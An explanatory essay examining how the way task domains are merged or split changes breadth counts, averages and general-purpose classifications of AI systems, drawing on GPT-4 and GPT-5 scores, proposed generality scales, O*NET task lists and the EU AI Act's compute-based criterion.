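# How merging or splitting domains changes measures of AI breadth

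## What a breadth count is and why the list of domains matters

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and does little else, while ChatGPT translates, writes computer code, drafts letters and answers medical questions. Researchers and regulators call this difference generality, or breadth, and some of them want stricter rules for broad systems. Applying such rules requires measuring breadth. The obvious method is to list fields, test the system in each one, and count the fields in which it does well.

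The same test results can make a system count as broad or narrow, depending on how the list of domains divides up the fields. One list may include mathematics as a single domain, while another may list algebra, geometry and statistics separately. A system that is good at all three earns one point on the first list and three on the second, even though its answers are the same.

### Why a rule might single out general systems

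The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the most acute danger from AI comes from systems that combine autonomy (the ability to act without much human oversight), generality (breadth of scope), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He considers a system that lacks any one of these easier to manage. A self-driving car, for example, acts on its own but only drives, so he would leave it under existing regulation and add no extra liability.

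Aguirre argues that narrow systems are safer because their scope is predictable. A top chess program will play moves that no human could foresee, but it will only play chess. A general system can develop unexpected abilities. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text accurately, and the model developed many abilities that its trainers neither intended nor predicted. An official who approves a chess program therefore knows roughly what it will be doing next year, but can't be as confident about a general system.

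Much of the law Aguirre proposes would depend on this distinction. Developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable for harm even if they were not at fault. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system is narrow, with "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks". Aguirre also proposes that developers only have to register with a national authority before training a system that is strong in two of the properties, but get the authority's approval for a safety and security plan before training one that is strong in all three. A judgement about generality alone can therefore determine whether a developer needs that approval.

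Aguirre acknowledges that breadth is not a complete measure of danger. He writes that an expert virology system should probably be in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. He also concedes that driving, nominally a narrow task, requires extensive knowledge of the real world to do reliably, which raises the question of whether driving is one task or several. Aguirre settles such questions by example. He classes GPT-4 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go, shogi and a set of Atari video games, as having strong generality, but not AlphaFold, self-driving cars or image generators. These examples are enough for the clear cases, but they don't give an official a procedure for classifying a new system.

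### Terms and formulas

A breadth count would tally the domains in which an AI system is competent. A **domain** is a category of tasks or abilities that the count treats as one unit. The **taxonomy** is the full list of domains, which often has levels, with mathematics at a coarse level and algebra and geometry beneath it. **Granularity** is how finely the taxonomy divides tasks and abilities. The **pass mark** is the score a system needs in a domain to count as competent there. The **breadth threshold** is the level of breadth at which a rule classes a system as general.

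Suppose the taxonomy has *n* domains, the system's scores in them are *s*₁, *s*₂, … *s*ₙ, and the pass mark is *p*. Three measures are then available:

- **Breadth count** = the number of domains in which *s*ᵢ ≥ *p*
- **Breadth share** = breadth count ÷ *n*
- **Average score** = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) ÷ *n*

A system's average score and its breadth count can lead to very different conclusions about its ability. With a pass mark of 60, a system that scores 59 in every domain has an average of 59 and a breadth count of zero.

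Merging several domains into one is **lumping**, and dividing one into several is **splitting**. The words come from British botany. According to Glenn Branch's *Whence Lumpers and Splitters?*, published by NCSE, Charles Babington wrote of the "lumper of species" in a paper read in 1840, and Edward Newman used "hair-splitting" alongside "lumping" in 1845. In 1855, the botanist Hewett Watson told Charles Darwin that the lumpers would reduce the world's vascular plants to about 60,000 species, while the splitters would raise them to 300,000.

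### One set of results, seven lists

An invented example shows how much grouping domains can change a breadth count. A system is tested in four domains with a pass mark of 60 out of 100. It passes translation with 90 and document summarising with 70, but fails arithmetic with 40 and route planning with 20. For now, the score of a merged domain is the unweighted mean of its parts' scores.

| Taxonomy | Domain scores | Count | Share | Average |
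|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original four domains | 90, 70, 40, 20 | 2 | 50% | 55.0 |
| Merge two passes (translation, summarising) | 80, 40, 20 | 1 | 33% | 46.7 |
| Merge two failures (arithmetic, route planning) | 90, 70, 30 | 2 | 67% | 63.3 |
| Merge a pass and a failure (translation, arithmetic) | 65, 70, 20 | 2 | 67% | 51.7 |
| Merge a pass and a failure (summarising, arithmetic) | 90, 55, 20 | 1 | 33% | 55.0 |
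| Split translation into Spanish, Arabic and Hindi | 95, 90, 85, 70, 40, 20 | 4 | 67% | 66.7 |
| Split summarising into news and contracts | 90, 95, 45, 40, 20 | 2 | 40% | 58.0 |

Merging the two passes makes the system look narrower on all three measures, because two passes become one and failures make up more of the list. Merging the two failures raises the share and the average, because the list then has one fewer failure. The count stays at two because it includes only passes.

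Merging a passed domain with a failed one has a less predictable effect. Translation's score is high enough that merging it with arithmetic produces a pass, so the failure disappears and the share of domains passed rises to 67%. The average score falls, however, so the same merger makes the system look both broader and weaker. Summarising has a lower score, and merging it with arithmetic gives 55, which is below the pass mark, so a pass is lost.

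Splitting a passed domain usually makes the system look broader, as with the three languages, but not always. The score of 70 for summarising is the average of 95 on news articles and 45 on contracts. When the examiner separates them, the number of domains passed stays the same and the share passed drops to 40%.

Merging two domains can never raise the breadth count, because two passes become one, two failures remain a failure, and a pass and a failure become at most one pass. Splitting a domain can therefore never lower the count. Finer lists tend to produce higher counts, so a count of 12 means very little unless the reader knows how many domains were listed and how finely the author divided them. The share of domains passed can rise or fall after either change. Merging two domains changes the average score by (*A* − *m*) ÷ (*n* − 1), where *A* is the old average, *m* is the mean of the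 merged pair and *n* is the old number of domains, so the average rises when the pair is weaker than average and falls when it is stronger.

Even with the same test papers, whether a system counts as general can depend on the list of domains and the breadth threshold. If a rule classes a system as general when it passes in more than half of the domains, the invented system is general on three of the seven lists. If the rule instead requires passes in three domains, the system is general only on the list that is split into languages. If the rule requires an average score of 60, the system is general on two lists.

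The result also depends on how the merged domain is scored. Suppose there are 300 questions on summarising and 100 on arithmetic. If the examiner pools the questions instead of averaging the two scores, the merged score rises from 55 to 62.5 and the domain passes. A stricter examiner might require a pass in every part, in which case a domain that merges arithmetic with translation would still fail. The examiner could also drop domains and average over all the questions in the test. Regrouping cannot change that average, but whoever decides how many questions to write on each subject then sets the subjects' weights.

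### A scale with a majority in it

Researchers already use definitions that require a total count of domains. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates the generality of AI agents, systems that pursue goals with limited outside control, on a scale from G.0 to G.5. An agent at G.0 can do nothing in any domain. At G.1 it masters one task, such as a single game, and at G.2 a family of closely related tasks, such as board games. G.3 covers several domains that call on different cognitive capabilities. An agent reaches G.4 when it can operate successfully across "the majority of human cognitive task domains", and G.5 when it can do everything in all of them.

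Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't list the domains, so there is no way to tell when a system succeeds in a majority of them. Psychologists could supply a list, but the best-known candidate, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human mental abilities, has a coarse version and a fine one. The definition also sets no pass mark, since "operate successfully" could mean almost any standard. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote an earlier definition, from Morris and colleagues, that does set standards. It defines generality as the range of tasks in which a system reaches a target level of performance, with the targets given as percentiles of skilled adults.

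The lower levels also depend on grouping. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Waymo's self-driving car at G.2 because it handles the bundle of tasks that make up driving and navigation. Yet they list route planning, obstacle avoidance and compliance with traffic rules among its subgoals, and someone who splits domains finely could count each of these as a domain. They put ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3 for information retrieval, advice and translation. Someone who merges domains could group all of these as language tasks, with text as input and output, and move it down to G.2.

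Existing definitions disagree about how general MuZero is. Aguirre lists it as strongly general. On the other scale, mastery of board games is only G.2, and MuZero reaches G.3 only if Atari games count as a separate domain with different cognitive demands. The ratings differ partly because Aguirre also gives weight to the ability to learn new tasks, which a count of present skills would miss, and partly because of disagreement over whether games are one domain or many.

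The scale is still useful for its purpose, which is to sketch profiles of different agents side by side. A rough scale is enough to tell AlphaGo, which only plays Go, from ChatGPT. But other researchers have begun to treat the scale as a means of evaluation. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reprints levels one to five in a survey of metrics and benchmarks for agents, again without a list of domains to define "majority". If a regulator attached duties to G.4, the missing list would start to cost somebody money.

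### Whether any law sets a number

The United States does not seem close to putting a domain count into federal law. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and the reported terms of two federal drafts that circulated that year include no domain count. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The framework behind it covers developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

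The other draft, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, works similarly. It would bind companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the most powerful models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Revenue and deaths are easier to count than domains, which may be partly why people drafting bills use them. The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, does make breadth part of a legal category, but the phrase it uses, "a wide range of distinct tasks", doesn't specify how many.

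Aguirre's proposal would leave the definitions of "narrow" and the other terms to standards developed later by company consortia, working with nongovernmental organisations and government agencies. To qualify for the lighter liability, a developer would write a safety case arguing that its system fits the definition, and an agency or an accredited auditor would approve or reject the case. If the standards rely on counting domains, the people who write them will have to decide whether mathematics is one domain or three.

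## GPT-4 and GPT-5 rescored under different groupings

Psychologists have worked on a version of this decision for more than a century, dividing up human abilities instead of AI tasks. They give people many mental tests and compare the scores. People who do well on any one test tend to do well on the others, as Kyllonen notes in a chapter for the OECD, but some pairs of tests correlate more strongly than others. A statistical method called factor analysis uses these differences to sort the tests into groups, and each group becomes a candidate for a separate ability.

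The best-known result is the **Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory**, which arranges abilities in three levels. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, with one general ability at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. For example, the broad ability of visual processing includes the narrow ability of spatial scanning, which a person uses to find the way through a printed maze.

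Someone counting domains could use any of the three levels, and researchers disagree about the middle one. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reduces the broad abilities to five domains to measure how closely AI systems resemble human minds. Four are quantitative knowledge, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, visual processing and language. The fifth combines the senses and movement and carries half the total weight, so a system with full marks in the other four and zero in the fifth would score 0.5 out of 1. The list omits memory and speed because Da Pelo and colleagues expected to capture them in a separate measure of performance.

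### A test built on ten broad abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues including McGrew (2025), selects different abilities from the same theory. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its mental abilities. The paper gives each of ten broad abilities 10 points and divides each into narrow abilities worth between one and six points. A system that earns all 100 points counts as AGI.

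The framework is a list of tasks that anyone can grade by hand, using the best tests available at the time. To test working memory, an examiner might give the system four words, three of them made up, and ask for the made-up ones in alphabetical order. To test long-term memory storage, the examiner might ask for an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day. The table shows the published scores for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. The last three columns show how many narrow abilities each domain contains and in how many of them each system earned at least half of the available points.

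| Broad ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Narrow abilities | GPT-4 passes | GPT-5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
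| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **47** | **14** | **28** |

Much stronger models have appeared since. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the model might come to mark the creation of AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Astra would therefore probably score above GPT-5's seven points for on-the-spot reasoning.

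The calculations below use GPT-4 and GPT-5 because full sets of scores for newer systems are harder to find. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives results only for these two models, and AGI Society notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the dimensions that researchers have proposed. Using older models matters little for testing how a breadth measure responds to regrouping, since the arithmetic is the same for any model.

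### Five lists, the same points

The 47 subscores can be added up at several levels without changing any of them. Each list below is a single-level grouping, meaning that all its domains come from one level. A merged domain pools the points of its parts. The pass mark is half of the available points, chosen for this exercise because Hendrycks and colleagues don't set one for individual domains. The average weights every domain on the list equally.

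| Grouping | GPT-4 passes | GPT-4 average | GPT-5 passes | GPT-5 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 narrow abilities | 14 (30%) | 27% | 28 (60%) | 54% |
| 10 broad abilities | 2 (20%) | 27% | 5 (50%) | 57% |
| 9 broad abilities (long-term memory merged) | 2 (22%) | 28% | 5 (56%) | 61% |
| 4 groups | 1 (25%) | 26% | 2 (50%) | 54% |
| 1 overall domain | 0 (0%) | 27% | 1 (100%) | 57% |

The four groups are those on the project website: acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output. The domains in each are inferred here from the group names. Acquired knowledge includes general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Perception includes the visual and auditory domains, central executive includes reasoning, working memory and both long-term memory domains, and output includes only speed. GPT-5 scores 97%, 50%, 38% and 30% in the four groups. Memory retrieval could arguably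 belong with acquired knowledge. Moving it there would still leave GPT-5 with two passes, but would lower its average from 54% to 50%.

Suppose a system counts as general when it passes in more than half of the domains, which is one reading of the "majority" in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level G.4. GPT-5 is then general on the lists of 47, nine and one, but not on the lists of ten and four, where it passes exactly half. GPT-4 isn't general on any of the five lists.

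A rule that requires a fixed number of passes does worse. If the threshold is at least ten domains, GPT-5 qualifies easily on the list of 47, but so does GPT-4, which scored only 27 of the 100 points. On the list of ten, a system must pass every domain, so GPT-5 fails because it scored zero in one. On lists with fewer than ten domains, no system could qualify.

### Why the average moves less

GPT-5's average stays between 54% and 61% on all five lists, while its breadth count runs from 1 to 28. The reason is in how the two measures use the list. If *f*ᵢ is the fraction of the available points that a system earned on narrow ability *i*, every average in the table has the form

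*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₄₇*f*₄₇,

where the weights *w* are positive and add up to 1. Regrouping changes the weights but leaves the 47 fractions alone. When someone splits a domain, its parts have to share the total weight with everything else, so a longer list doesn't produce a larger average simply by being longer. A breadth count has no such constraint. It equals the share of domains passed multiplied by the number of domains, and that number grows from 1 to 47.

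The remaining movement in GPT-5's average comes mostly from two weak areas. GPT-5 earned 20% of the points for long-term memory and 30% of those for speed. Together, these areas carry 22% of the weight on the list of nine, 30% on the list of ten, 32% on the list of 47 and 38% on the list of four. GPT-5's average is highest on the list of nine, where they carry the least weight. GPT-4's average barely moves because its scores in these two areas are close to its overall average of 27%.

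A threshold can still fall inside the range of scores. If the rule requires an average of 55%, GPT-5 counts as general on three of the five lists, and if it requires 60%, only on the list of nine. Mixed-level groupings, which keep some branches of a taxonomy whole and split others, would widen the range. The scores on the single-level lists do, however, fit well with the looser description in AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, which says the framework puts GPT-5 roughly halfway to AGI.

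### One long-term memory or two

The list of nine follows McGrew's list of broad abilities in treating "long-term storage and retrieval" as a single domain. Hendrycks and colleagues divide it in two. Storage is the ability to learn and keep new information. Retrieval covers how fluently a system draws on what it already knows and whether it avoids hallucinations (invented facts). GPT-5 earned none of the ten points for storage and four of the ten for retrieval, all four for fluency.

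Pooling these two failures turns them into one, with 4 points out of 20. As in the invented example, the share rises, from 50% to 56%, a majority. The average also rises, by (57 − 20) ÷ 9, or about 4.1 points.

There is a good argument for scoring memory storage and retrieval separately, because they are different weaknesses with different workarounds, which a single memory score would hide. Hendrycks and colleagues consider storage perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI, since a system that cannot keep learning has to relearn its context in every conversation. Developers work around this by letting models read very long inputs, and they reduce hallucinations by connecting models to search tools. But the split also raises long-term memory's share of the total from a ninth to a fifth. Whether a fifth is the right share is a judgement about how much memory matters, which factor analysis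 of human test scores can't settle.

McGrew's list separates processing speed from reaction time, but *A Definition of AGI* combines them in a single speed domain, according to the matching by Jolakoski and colleagues. Reversing both this merger and the split of long-term memory produces another list of ten domains. Five of the ten speed tests cover scanning, comparing, reading, writing and arithmetic, and GPT-5 passes three of them. It fails the other five, which include reaction times and moving a mouse pointer. If the first five count as processing speed and the rest as reaction time, GPT-5 gains a pass, for a total of six domains out of ten and an average of 58%. GPT-4 passes three, with an average of 28%.

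CHC theory can supply two lists of ten broad abilities. GPT-5 passes half of the abilities on one list and a majority on the other, so a rule that specified only "the ten broad abilities of CHC theory" would not be precise enough to classify GPT-5.

The memory domains cause even more trouble when the list is very short. For their model of how AI use might affect human thinking, Jolakoski and colleagues needed only two scores, one for fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) and one for crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and skills). They counted reasoning, working memory and speed as fluid, and knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and both long-term memory domains as crystallised. They left out vision and hearing. Under this grouping, GPT-5 scores 46.7% for fluid intelligence and 66.0% for crystallised.

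In the paper's alternative groupings, moving the two long-term memory domains to the fluid side changes the two scores to 36.0% and 96.7%, and dropping those domains gives 46.7% and 96.7%. The plain average of the two scores rises from 56% to 66% in the first case and to 72% in the second. Adding vision and hearing to either side changed the paper's own index, the ratio of the AI's combined score to a human baseline, by at most 0.03.

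GPT-5 passes one of the two domains in every version, so the breadth count is steadier than the average here. With only two domains, a failed area can lower half of the average or none of it, depending on where it goes. The average was steadier on the five single-level lists partly because they didn't change the weights much.

### Results close to the pass mark

GPT-5 earned exactly half of the points, the minimum for a pass, in culture, inductive reasoning, visual perception and cross-modal working memory (keeping track of information across text, sound and images). It also earned exactly half in the perception group, with 10 points out of 20. If a pass required more than half of the points, GPT-5 would have 24 passes out of 47 instead of 28, and would pass one of the four groups instead of two.

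The published subscores are all whole points, so ties are common. Seventeen of the 47 narrow abilities are worth a single point, so a system gets either full credit or none for each of them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the tests vary in precision and that different graders could reach different totals.

The summary table in the first version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 five points for working memory and a total of 58%, although the working memory subscores added up to four. The later version has four points and 57%. This correction barely changes the average, but because five points counts as a pass, it reduces the number of domains passed from six out of ten, a majority, to five.

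The choice of pass mark also changes how much the grouping matters:

| Pass mark | 47 narrow | 10 broad | 9 broad | 4 groups | 1 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of points | 28 (60%) | 5 (50%) | 5 (56%) | 2 (50%) | 1 (100%) |
| 60% of points | 24 (51%) | 5 (50%) | 5 (56%) | 1 (25%) | 0 (0%) |
| 100% of points | 21 (45%) | 2 (20%) | 2 (22%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

The bottom row is closest to the paper's own standard, in which full marks represent a highly proficient, well-educated adult. GPT-5 meets that standard in 45% of the narrow abilities but only 20% of the broad ones (reading and writing, and mathematics). At such a high pass mark, a merged domain fails if any part of it is weak. GPT-5 fails acquired knowledge because it loses a single point, for culture. Splitting has the reverse effect. GPT-4 has full marks in none of the ten broad abilities but in ten of the 47 narrow ones,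 so it would satisfy a rule of "at least ten domains" even at the strictest pass mark if the narrow abilities were counted.

### What equal weights can settle

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten domains equal weight to prioritise breadth and to cover the major areas of cognition. They describe this as one of many possible configurations and say that "more discretionary weighting schemes could be reasonable". Equal weighting still depends on how the domains are listed, since long-term memory gets a different weight in a list of nine domains than in a list of ten.

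The paper weights the narrower abilities unequally, giving retrieval fluency six points and simple reaction time one. If all 47 had equal weights, moving a mouse pointer quickly would count as much as reading comprehension, and speed would make up 21% of the average only because it has ten parts. Few people would defend those proportions. The ten-domain list is more sensible in this respect, because a domain's importance doesn't depend on how many narrow tests someone thinks of for it.

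Its other advantage is that nobody designed it around a particular model's results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework because earlier psychological theory fixed its structure, so nobody can drop the domains a system fails without openly revising the definition. This helps prevent developers from choosing domains after the tests. It doesn't help with the choice of domains before the tests, since the theory allowed more than one option, as the memory and speed domains show.

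The divisions may not suit machines at all, because psychologists grouped the tests by how people's scores vary together. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that this kind of statistical association doesn't reveal a mechanism inside the system, and that comparing different families of models requires separate evidence that the test items keep their meaning across families. It also reports a case in which language models' rankings on human psychological tests failed to predict their rankings on matched practical tasks. For sexism and racism, models that ranked higher on the tests tended to rank lower on the tasks.

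GPT-5's profile is a reason to take the objection seriously. A person who had mastered calculus but couldn't remember an address until the evening would probably have a neurological disorder, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have strong general knowledge and no measurable long-term memory storage. If researchers grouped abilities by how scores vary across AI systems, they might arrive at different broad domains, and those domains might change as the systems changed.

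Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead. A system could score 90% overall with 0% on memory storage, and they think this form of amnesia would severely limit it. They recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the total. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all 47 narrow abilities, so no list of domains can make GPT-4 look broader as long as both systems are scored with the same grouping, weights and pass marks. The choice of list can still determine whether GPT-5 counts as general.

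## Counting tasks from an official list: the EU proposals and what replaced them

European lawmakers faced the same difficulty with tasks instead of mental abilities. The AI Act places duties on developers of **general-purpose AI models**. Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of products by other companies. The definition mentions self-supervised training, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its training data, but only as a typical case. It excludes models that a developer is still using for research or prototyping before release.

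The Act sets no pass mark for "competently", no threshold for "wide range" and no taxonomy for telling "distinct" tasks apart. A model that translates between English and 20 other languages could therefore count as performing one task (translation), 20 (one per language) or 40 (one per language and direction).

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if a model meets the definition, its developer has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

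### Ten tasks from an official list

Earlier drafts were vaguer. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed to cover any system that its provider intends for "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, translation and question answering. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) warned in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* that this wording might cover methods as simple as linear regression. They also cite a survey of European start-ups in which 45% said their systems were general-purpose under the draft and another 13% weren't sure.

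Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, had already suggested two more exact definitions in April 2022. Under the one he preferred, a system would be general-purpose if it scored above *x* percent, with *x* left unspecified, on an official EU test suite for generality. Under his temporary alternative, a system would qualify if people could reasonably foresee it carrying out, without substantial modification, a broad range of tasks from an official EU list, for example ten or more.

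The temporary definition measures breadth by counting tasks, with a threshold of ten. Its attraction is that a developer couldn't argue that translating and summarising are one task if the official list had an entry for each. But the EU had no such list, and Moës's wording sets no minimum level of performance. Uuk and colleagues point out that a crude autocomplete program could in theory write the rest of a complex report, but badly, so they want any count of tasks to take performance into account.

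They also looked for existing lists that the EU might use. The longest, from the US Department of Labor's occupation database O\*NET, had about 19,500 task statements. O\*NET also groups work into about 300 "intermediate work activities". BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks, including identifying the legal moves in a chess position. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford, uses a few broad categories such as vision, language and speech.

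Ten entries would be 0.05% of the O\*NET task statements, 3.3% of the intermediate activities and 4.7% of BIG-bench. Uuk and colleagues name only seven of the AI Index's broad categories, so a system might do everything on that list and still count fewer than ten.

They argue that the entries in any list should overlap as little as possible and be abstract enough to be meaningful but concrete enough to apply. O\*NET's task statements overlap too much. Uuk and colleagues give the example of "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them, which the database treats as distinct tasks although they could easily be one.

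The current O\*NET database still makes a similar distinction. Its 16 task statements for economists separate advice by verb, with one for providing advice on economic relationships and another for formulating recommendations for solving economic problems. At the next level up, the database divides advice by subject, separating business matters from public policy.

Uuk and colleagues also warn that a rule starting at ten tasks would give a developer a reason to stop at nine, or to fail some of the tests on purpose. Besides counting tasks, they suggest measuring how well a system performs them, how easily it adapts to new ones, and whether it develops abilities that nobody trained it for. A system that passed an agreed threshold on any of these four measures would count as general-purpose. This would make evasion harder, because a developer would have to stay below every threshold. It would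 also make an overgenerous task list more damaging, since a narrow system could qualify on that list alone.

### One translation assistant, three counts

The current version of O\*NET has 18,838 task statements, each belonging to exactly one occupation, according to O\*NET's *Task Statements*. The next level up is detailed work activities, followed by intermediate work activities, of which O\*NET's *GWAs to IWAs* lists 332.

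Suppose a company builds an assistant for interpreters and translators, and it does nothing else. That restriction is a strong assumption for a product based on a large language model. Uuk and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, whose players found prompts that let them use all the underlying model's abilities.

O\*NET's *Interpreters and Translators* lists 17 tasks. The assistant can plausibly do 12 of them, including translating speech and documents, compiling terminology, consulting dictionaries, checking technical terms and proofreading. It can't travel with tourists, supervise other translators, agree fees with clients or teach parents and staff what an educational interpreter does. Following a code of ethics is also excluded because it is hard to count as a task that software performs.

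Three of the occupation's ten detailed work activities match the excluded tasks by name, which leaves seven: the three are training others, conferring with clients and providing educational information to the public. Each detailed activity belongs to one intermediate activity, and several can share the same one, so the assistant covers at most seven intermediate activities. Matching by name is rough, but if two of the three exclusions were wrong, the assistant would still cover fewer than ten.

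| O\*NET level | Whole occupation | Translation assistant | General under the ten-task rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task statements | 17 | 12 | Yes |
| Detailed work activities | 10 | 7 | No |
| Intermediate work activities | 10 at most | 7 at most | No |
| Occupations | 1 | 1 | No |

So a program that only translates counts as general-purpose at the finest level but narrow at every other level. At the intermediate level, even a system that did everything a human translator does would reach ten only if each of its detailed activities fell under a different heading. At the level of occupations, a strict examiner might give the assistant zero because it can't do the whole job.

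A threshold proportional to the list's length would fix this case. Ten is about 3% of 332, and the same share of 18,838 is about 567 tasks, far more than 12. But the long list also repeats the same skills, because each statement belongs to one occupation. Translators proofread translations, medical transcriptionists correct the spelling and grammar of dictated reports, and economists review documents written by others. A program that only corrects text could be credited with a task in each of these occupations, and it would need just seven more from the rest of the database to count as general under Moës's rule.

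The intermediate activities would probably merge most of these duplicates, so they are the better of the two O\*NET lists for this purpose. But O\*NET's developers wrote both lists to describe jobs and had no reason to make the entries equally large or equally hard for a machine.

### From tasks to computing power

The AI Act became law in 2024 without an official list of tasks or a required number of them. In July 2025, the European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The Commission concluded that a precise list of tasks was "not feasible" because these models can do such varied things, and that developers needed conditions that are simple to check.

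The Commission's "indicative criterion" requires that a model was trained using more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other type of output brings such a wide range of capabilities.

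For many language models, a developer can estimate the training compute with a short formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The Commission works through several unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training data, so its compute is about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, above it. The Act's recital 98, on which the Commission bases its approach, treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality, and that test would sort these two models the other way round.

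Results close to the threshold are uncertain, as they were with the pass marks for GPT-5. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, and an error that large could put the smaller model's true compute at about 0.9 × 10²³ FLOP, below the threshold.

The consultation draft had proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, ten times lower than the final 10²³, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explains that several reference models in its draft fell below 10²³ FLOP, but that academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, so they didn't represent the models the Act should cover. This is a sensible reason to leave out research models, but it isn't evidence that models between the two figures perform a narrow range of tasks. When the final version came out, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new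 threshold and another 126 that might be, as The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported.

### How the question of distinct tasks returns

The criterion is only a presumption. Paragraph 20 of the guidelines allows exceptions, which it says apply "exceptionally", in both directions. A model that meets the criterion isn't general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or can't competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a model that doesn't meet it is general-purpose if it has both qualities. Anyone who relies on an exception therefore has to apply the original phrase from the Act without a list of tasks, a pass mark or a set number of tasks.

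The Commission gives examples instead of a method. Most of the specialised models it describes use 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. Some only transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images, repair damaged images or write songs. The Commission says each of these meets the criterion but is not general-purpose if it can do only "a narrow set of tasks". Models for chess, video games, weather or physical systems don't produce the kind of output the criterion requires, and the Commission adds that their narrow set of tasks confirms they are not general-purpose.

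All of these examples group several activities together. A model that plays chess, Go, shogi and seven video games performs ten tasks if each game counts as one, but the Commission puts "playing chess or video games" in a single narrow set. DeepMind's MuZero, which Aguirre classes as strongly general, would therefore be outside the rules.

Transcription could be divided just as finely. O\*NET's entry for *Medical Transcriptionists* lists 15 tasks, including separate ones for taking dictation, transcribing it, distinguishing homonyms, expanding abbreviations and correcting the text. A medical dictation product that also edited and filed the reports could cover ten of these tasks.

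The Commission merges tasks more in some areas than in others. It says image generators may be general-purpose because they can produce "a wide range of visual outputs", which suit a wide range of tasks. It treats generating music as narrow, although a song generator can also produce a wide range of outputs, from lullabies to advertising jingles. The Commission could reply that people use pictures for more purposes than songs, in design, teaching and engineering as well as entertainment. It may be right, but this is a judgement about how to divide up uses, and anyone writing a list of tasks would have had to make it openly. Aguirre judges differently and leaves image generators out of his strongly general class.

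These problems don't affect the typical case. A large chatbot trained on text from across the internet is general-purpose on any reasonable list, and the Commission's compute criterion classifies it without an argument about tasks. The problems matter for specialized models trained with a lot of compute and general models trained with little. The second group could grow, because developers can train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), and the guidelines don't count the compute used to train the large model.

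### The argument over compute

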